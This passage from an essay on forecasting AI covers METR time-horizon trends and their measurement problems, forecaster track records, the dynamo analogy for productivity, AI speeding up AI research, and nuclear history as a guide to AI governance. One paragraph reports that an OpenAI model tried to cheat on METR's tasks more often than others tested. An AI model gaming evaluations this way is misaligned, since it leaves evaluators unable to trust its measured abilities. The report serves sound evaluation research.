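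The short, poorly supported trend did better here. Short trends did worse for internet traffic, where a two-year burst misled investors, and for DNA sequencing after 2011. A forecaster in March 2025 could not have known from the series alone whether the short trend would do better this time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

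Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it was to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, she extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration, and estimated a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. She called her forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed more than 100 hours instead. A horizon of a working week by November is near the top of her first range and well short of her second guess.

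### Problems with the measure

METR has published many of the criticisms itself. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Changing the tasks, without adding any new models, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had timed human completions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

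Doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When a METR researcher changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 35%, and that the choice of tasks often mattered more, shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

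Errors of that size shift forecast dates only a little. If the horizon doubles every four months, a twofold error moves a date by four months. Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried to cheat on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. eWEEK (2026), a technology news site, reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. On the same trend, that gap moves a date by about a year and a half. The higher figure is also far above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considered measurements from that set of tasks unreliable.

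In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 3-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the time-horizon scale. This can't explain the growth since then, which all took place above 30 minutes.

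### Newer forecasts

Some recent forecasters have done much better than the tournament's participants. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

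| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

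These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and many respondents had already seen OpenAI's new o3 model raise the FrontierMath score to 24%. Respondents also chose to take part, so the result doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters in general. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as the rest. When respondents explained forecasts that proved too low, as on Cybench, they had often failed to extend the existing trend or assumed companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

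The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys have continued to guess too low. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, the set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved, between them, three of the five that GPT-5.2 got right.

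In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's stricter 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed four times in five. It stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The superforecasters on the panel expected 3.5 hours, so they were no longer more cautious than the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

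Fast progress also makes tests obsolete. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters then have to start again with a harder test that has no history. They also have to guess how its difficulty compares with the old test's, which requires a judgment about similarity rather than extrapolation.

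### From benchmarks to real work

The people who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for questions like these.

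Judging by revenue, customers found AI more useful than the forecasters expected, but revenue doesn't measure which work AI can do. METR warns against reading too much into its own trend on that question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The people METR timed also knew as little about each project as a new freelancer would, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

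One reason to expect this gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which most benchmarks also require. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the kind of work that training improves fastest. A trend in their scores may be accurate for similar work but too steep for everything else, much as the most easily found disease genes misled forecasters about common diseases.

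METR's November update included some new tasks without clear scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Two tasks are a small sample, and one round of results can't show how fast models are improving at them. But on RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems do have clear scores, the best model had passed the human experts' level almost a year earlier.

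## Do past technologies show how fast AI will change the economy?

A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do still has to predict how soon employers will reorganise their work around it. The best precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to argue that computers would raise productivity after a long delay. American productivity growth rose sharply in 1995 but slowed again within a decade. In 2026 ordinary businesses are using AI much as David's comparison would lead us to expect. The comparison is much less useful for interpreting the evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research, because electric motors were not used to design better motors.

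### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American output per hour was slowing while companies were buying computers in large numbers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives growth rates of about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

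David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, replied that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share did not reach half until about 1920, and productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

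The delay came from the way steam had shaped factories. A single engine turned long iron shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Every shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners built compact factories several storeys high to keep machines close to the engine, and placed each machine where the shafts could drive it, which was often not the best place for the work.

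At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy and changed little else. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of production, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, let in light through the roof, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

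Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. Their old buildings and engines still worked. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* says the new layout also gave workers more autonomy, so owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

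That estimate is a correlation, and other things changed over the same period. Mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable, and new limits on immigration raised wages, which gave owners another reason to use labour more efficiently. Still, David described a mechanism as well as a resemblance, so his analogy meets Hesse's causal condition.

### Was David right about computers?

David expected computers to raise productivity once companies had built up the skills, software and ways of working that made them useful. He wrote in 2000 that such changes typically take "decades, rather than years", and that a strong recovery in productivity was likely but not guaranteed. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright also saw signs of faster growth ahead.

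Growth in American output per hour did recover, rising from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% between 1995 and 2004. These are current official figures, which are a little higher than those David had. Two Federal Reserve economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the initial speed-up. Fast growth continued after the telecom bubble burst, so the bubble can't have been the main cause.

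But growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019. Nine years of the faster rate left output per hour roughly 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but not a lasting change in the growth rate.

The forecast was good on direction but poor on timing, because David's comparison gave no clear starting point. He likened the computer in 1990 to the dynamo in 1900, which, taken literally, put the surge around 2010 to 2020, after it had already ended. Counting 40 years from the first commercial computers of 1951 gives 1991, which is close, but nobody had a reason to choose 1951 as the starting point in advance. David himself warned against taking the parallel too far.

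In *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), the economist Chad Syverson compared the electrical era, starting in 1890, with the computer era, starting in 1970. In both, growth in output per hour was slow for about 25 years, surged for about nine, and then slumped. A second surge began around 1932 in the electrical era, so on the same schedule the computer era's would have begun around 2012. Syverson cautioned that the past pattern was no guarantee, and American output per hour grew by only about 1% a year from 2012 to 2019.

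The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1999 that computers became cheaper much faster than electricity did, so the reasons for slow adoption may have been different. David answered such sceptics with further evidence that electrification and computerisation had much in common. I think the later record supports David on the need for reorganisation. Europe could buy the same computers as America, yet growth in its output per hour fell after 1995, from about 2.4% a year to 1.5%. If cheap computers had been enough, that growth should have surged in Europe as it did in America.

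Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity growth, but these three cases are too few and too varied to show whether to expect AI's surge in 2030 or 2060. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added very little to British productivity growth until after 1830, six decades after James Watt's patent. The delay was roughly 60 years or more for steam, 40 for electricity and somewhere between 25 and 45 for computers, depending on the starting date chosen for each.

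### Adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. In later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, the average was about 120 years for steam and motor ships, around 50 for the telephone and for electricity, about 15 for personal computers and mobile phones, and under ten for the internet.

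Some of this shortening arises because the data end in 2003. Mobile phones date from 1973, so no country can have a recorded lag of more than 30 years, and countries that had not adopted them by 2003 are missing from the average. For ships, lags of up to two centuries could be recorded. The drop from 120 years to under ten is probably too large for the cutoff to explain all of it.

Extending the trend toward shorter adoption lags would have correctly predicted that AI would reach almost every country very quickly. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. But a lag ends when somebody in a country starts using the technology, which for electricity happened decades before factories were rebuilt around it. Comin and Mestieri also found that while lags in poor and rich countries converged, the gap in how intensively they used each technology widened.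 Short lags are therefore poor evidence of how quickly businesses will reorganize around AI.

### Two readings of AI

The best-known forecast of a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Opposing forecasters expect AI to transform the economy much faster than either of those did. The table compares the premises of each side.

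| Premise | Decades of diffusion | Rapid acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant past cases | Electricity, computers, the internet | The agricultural and industrial revolutions, or none |
| What AI is | A tool that people fit into their work | A substitute for workers, including researchers |
| What sets the pace | Organisations, regulation, safety and learning from use | How fast AI can improve AI, and the supply of chips |
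| Where large effects begin | Gradually, industry by industry | Inside AI companies, then in the wider economy |

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and the diffusion of those products as people adopt them and adapt to them. Faster progress at one stage need not speed up the next. In the software example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and might end with highly personalised software for everyone.

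"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Problems like these take time to find, and a hospital can't find them by running a better benchmark. The paper also cites an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but so seldom that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

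*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI belongs with past technologies. This objection is logically correct, because the industrial revolution also began gradually, and a slow start is consistent with almost any historical comparison.

### Growth modes and machines that do research

The economist Robin Hanson chose a much wider class. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years under farming, and 15 years in the industrial economy. Farming sped up growth by a factor of nearly 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Another change of the same kind would make output double every three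 weeks to three months.

This evidence is weak, as Hanson said. There have been only two transitions, nobody measured world output before modern times, and nothing in the series shows that a third transition is coming or that AI would cause it. But the evidence does rule out the argument that growth of a few per cent a year is a permanent feature of economies, since growth that fast would have seemed absurd for most of history.

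Davidson, whose base rate for general AI appeared in the previous section, asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Here he relied more on a mechanism. In many economic models of the distant past, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace workers and researchers, the loop resumes because extra output can pay for more AI.

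Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that each doubling of a technology takes 2<sup>*β*</sup> times as much research effort as the one before.
2. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of the technology doubles the amount of research AI can do.
3. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>*β*</sup>/2, or 2<sup>*β*−1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

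If *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes ten years, the next two take about seven and five years, and any number of doublings would take no more than about 34 years in total. In practice, something else, such as energy or materials, would run short first. If *β* is 1.5, the doublings take 10, 14 and 20 years, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

Computer chips provide a partial test. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly 21 times over that period, which implies a *β* of only about 0.2. Engineers were using computers to design better computers throughout. The simple model predicts that chip progress would have sped up enormously if computers had been doing all the research. Progress stayed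 close to one doubling every two years because people still did the parts of the work that computers couldn't.

This case shows that a technology can help to improve itself for decades without accelerating, which supports those who expect AI to change the economy gradually. But the limit was human labour, which those who expect rapid change think AI will replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions will go on setting the pace of the slow steps, such as redesigning a workplace, testing a product on real patients or deciding whom to trust with a decision. Their opponents think sufficiently capable AI will do much of this work itself. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes this case in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that people in fields such as medicine and law were already using general chatbots without waiting for specialised products. The same group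 wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In that scenario, the decisive use of AI takes place inside a single company, so slow hospitals and law firms can't hold it up.

Past technologies can't settle how fast AI will change the economy, because none of them could take over the work of adapting to it. A dynamo, for example, could not redesign a factory to use electric power. The claim that AI can do this kind of work is therefore a legitimate reason to say that this time is different, but only if the claim is true.

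### What ordinary businesses show

In 2026 most American workers and companies used AI lightly or not at all. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures reported in December in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" show that a quarter of businesses used AI. The two surveys are compatible because most businesses are small and most employees work for larger ones. McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

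These figures are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and the differences between industries also fit their prediction. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. These firms have few old buildings to replace and can usually correct mistakes easily, so David's explanation of the dynamo suggests they would adopt AI fastest.

The flat profit figure does not show that the dynamo analogy is right, though. The analogy predicts a long flat stretch before the gains arrive, but a technology that never delivers gains would look the same. Profits can also stay flat when a technology is very useful, if competition passes the benefit on to customers.

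The figures are also weak evidence against rapid acceleration. *AI 2027* predicts that the important changes of 2026 will happen inside AI companies, and Hanson and Davidson made no forecast for this year. Daily AI use by 16% of employees could occur in an economy about to be transformed or in one with decades of slow diffusion ahead.

Spending on AI looks more dramatic, but its acceleration may come from adding together companies that grow at different steady rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He also finds that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another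 starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. As Todd says, much depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate now that it is large. Railway investors in the 1840s were ruined by assuming that earlier growth rates would continue.

### What AI companies show

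Evidence from inside AI companies bears more directly on the dispute. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

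The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Only the first explanation would make the acceleration smaller than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument that AI is the main cause of the acceleration.

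If AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have raised researchers' productivity by much more. Cotra notes that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two have equal weight, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI initially had to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Because each new improvement is harder to find, she thinks the multiplier may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

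If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, the same reasoning gives a much smaller effect. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress. Algorithms would then be improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as normal, which would initially have required researchers to be only about three times as productive.

The *AI 2027* scenario forecast that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast later that year and three times as fast by January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's result is several months ahead of that timeline. That is right if the overall pace of progress has doubled, but if the true speed-up is 1.4 times, the scenario was slightly too fast. Either way, its forecast was more accurate than that of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who,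 according to Mowshowitz, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In October 2026, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This looks much like early electric factories, which used a new motor to turn the old shafts.

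A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI might have become more useful in those weeks, or he may have meant something looser than faster development from end to end. Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, and I give more weight to the measured report than to the interview.

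### Which evidence separates the two readings?

METR's result is the best evidence so far for rapid acceleration, since *AI 2027* predicted a speed-up of about this size at about this time. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who gave no rate for progress in AI methods and expect diffusion to be slow even when methods improve quickly. But it does weaken the use of electricity as a precedent for AI research itself. Google's report is evidence against an industry-wide speed-up by October, but not against one at Anthropic, and the two companies may be at different stages.

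The acceleration would be more informative if it continued. Davidson argues that better AI does more research, which should raise the pace again. If limits such as computing power for experiments hold back research, the pace should level off or fall back even as the models improve, as it did when computers helped to design chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

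Even if progress inside AI companies kept accelerating, that wouldn't settle how fast AI will change the economy. METR's measure covers tasks with clear answers, and hospitals would still have to find out whether a better model misses fewer cases of sepsis. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much more capable models should only slightly shorten the work of testing, retraining and reorganising in places like hospitals. If their opponents are right, employers should see measurable gains sooner after buying AI with each generation of models, even if they have to reorganise a good deal to use it. Surveys that record only whether a company uses AI can't show which is happening. Researchers would have to follow the same employers for several years and record when they bought AI, when they changed how they worked and when output rose.

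## Does nuclear history predict whether AI can be controlled internationally?

People who want governments to control advanced AI together often use the history of nuclear weapons to predict whether rival states will race, whether a leader can stay ahead, whether controlling a scarce input will limit who can build the technology, and whether treaties will hold. Each prediction carries over only if what caused the nuclear outcome is also present in AI, and only some of those causes are. The nuclear record gives good reason to expect that leads in AI will be short and that rivals will reject a treaty that would keep them in second place. It is a weaker guide to whether governments can control computer chips as they have controlled nuclear material.

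### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for papers and reports in English, then added others from their reference lists. She kept those that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case. The works deal with four problems:

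- how scientists and governments tried to control the technology in its first years
- how rival states compete and deter one another
- which international institutions and agreements might work, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a frequent model
- how a country should regulate safety at home, as it does for nuclear power stations

Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison don't require the two to be closely similar. For example, researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and point to bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

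This reply works for borrowing concepts and for widening the range of options, because neither involves a prediction. Learning from failed policies does, so it has to meet Hesse's causal condition that whatever made the nuclear policy fail must also exist in AI.

Concepts borrowed from nuclear history can also turn into predictions. One of Hatz's examples is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states don't try to dominate through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. The concept can describe a standoff even if AI competition has little in common with the Cold War, but it gives a reason to expect peace only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it. Nuclear deterrence relied instead on retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss.

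The selection rules also limit what the review can show. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. These rules suit a collection of lessons, but they may have left out people who considered the comparison and found nothing to learn.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads policymakers. They give three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. No AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. And even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards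 for a widely available technology. They identify features that plausibly affected the nuclear outcome, rather than making a general claim that AI is unique.

### Racing and staying ahead

Rivals will probably race to build better AI, but nuclear history adds little evidence for that prediction. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared being without nuclear weapons while the other had them, but companies would compete over AI for profit even if no government felt threatened. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed avoid calling AI competition overall an "arms race" because so many uses of AI are civilian.

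Most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb never did, a restraint that surprised forecasters in the 1960s. Many of them had an ally's protection and little other use for a bomb. A country that held back from AI would give up far more, so similar restraint is less likely.

The nuclear record is more useful for judging whether a leader can stay ahead. According to Vermeer, some American policymakers thought after 1945 that their monopoly might last indefinitely, and a 1946 law banned sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries. The monopoly ended in 1949. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviewed, concludes from the Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader's security matched that of the wartime bomb laboratory. Leaked ideas and the knowledge that something works help followers in AI too. Rivals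 can also buy access to an AI company's models and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he calculated the time between its release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the same index.

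| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends on the date of measurement.

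The estimated lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. All these estimates compare released models, and the leading companies may have better unreleased ones. Even ten months is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs.

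However, catching up means something different in AI. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with one test, whereas an AI developer can stay three months behind for years. How much this gap matters depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every seven months, a developer with a 93-day lead has AI that can finish tasks about 1.35 times as long as its rival's can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, the tasks are about 1.8 times as long. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

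### Are chips like uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration is enough to make a cartel work. Smugglers have taken many advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed.

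They exaggerate the contrast, though, when they write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. General Groves made a similar assumption about uranium ore, and Soviet prospectors proved him wrong. The lasting obstacle for countries that wanted a bomb was turning ore into enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, specialised plants. Advanced chips also come from a few very complex plants, so AI has a similar obstacle, at least for now.

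AI lacks other features that helped make nuclear weapons controllable. A bomb-maker must physically possess enriched uranium, but a company can use a chip on another continent. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas the amount of computing needed for a given AI result keeps falling. Inspectors would find chips harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Once a developer releases a trained model, people can copy it without the chips used to train it.

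The US government has already had to extend its controls to cover remote use. It began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, said a new rule would stop this workaround. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them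 on.

The same rule removed a category of controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had announced these controls in January 2025 and then said it would not enforce them. The remaining system relies heavily on controlling physical goods, as nuclear controls do.

It is too early to say whether the new rule works. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the rule took effect, so the three-month gap reflects only the earlier controls. Chinese developers stayed close behind despite those controls, but nobody knows how close they would have been without them. The United States also loosened some controls during the year. In January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government began considering some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

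There are signs that tighter limits slow developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others about three or four times its size, which is the kind of substitution Horowitz and Kahn expect.

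Distillation could also weaken the chip controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training models on the output of American models. A uranium cartel did not face this problem, because its customers could not learn to make uranium by using its reactors.

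Moonshot's forecast will be easy to check. If nobody released a better open-weight model for six months after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag on Raschka's measure would reach about eight months, and after a year it would reach about fourteen.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international body would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but in 1968 the two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they would get help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the five countries that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly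 every country eventually joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They infer that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability would mean.

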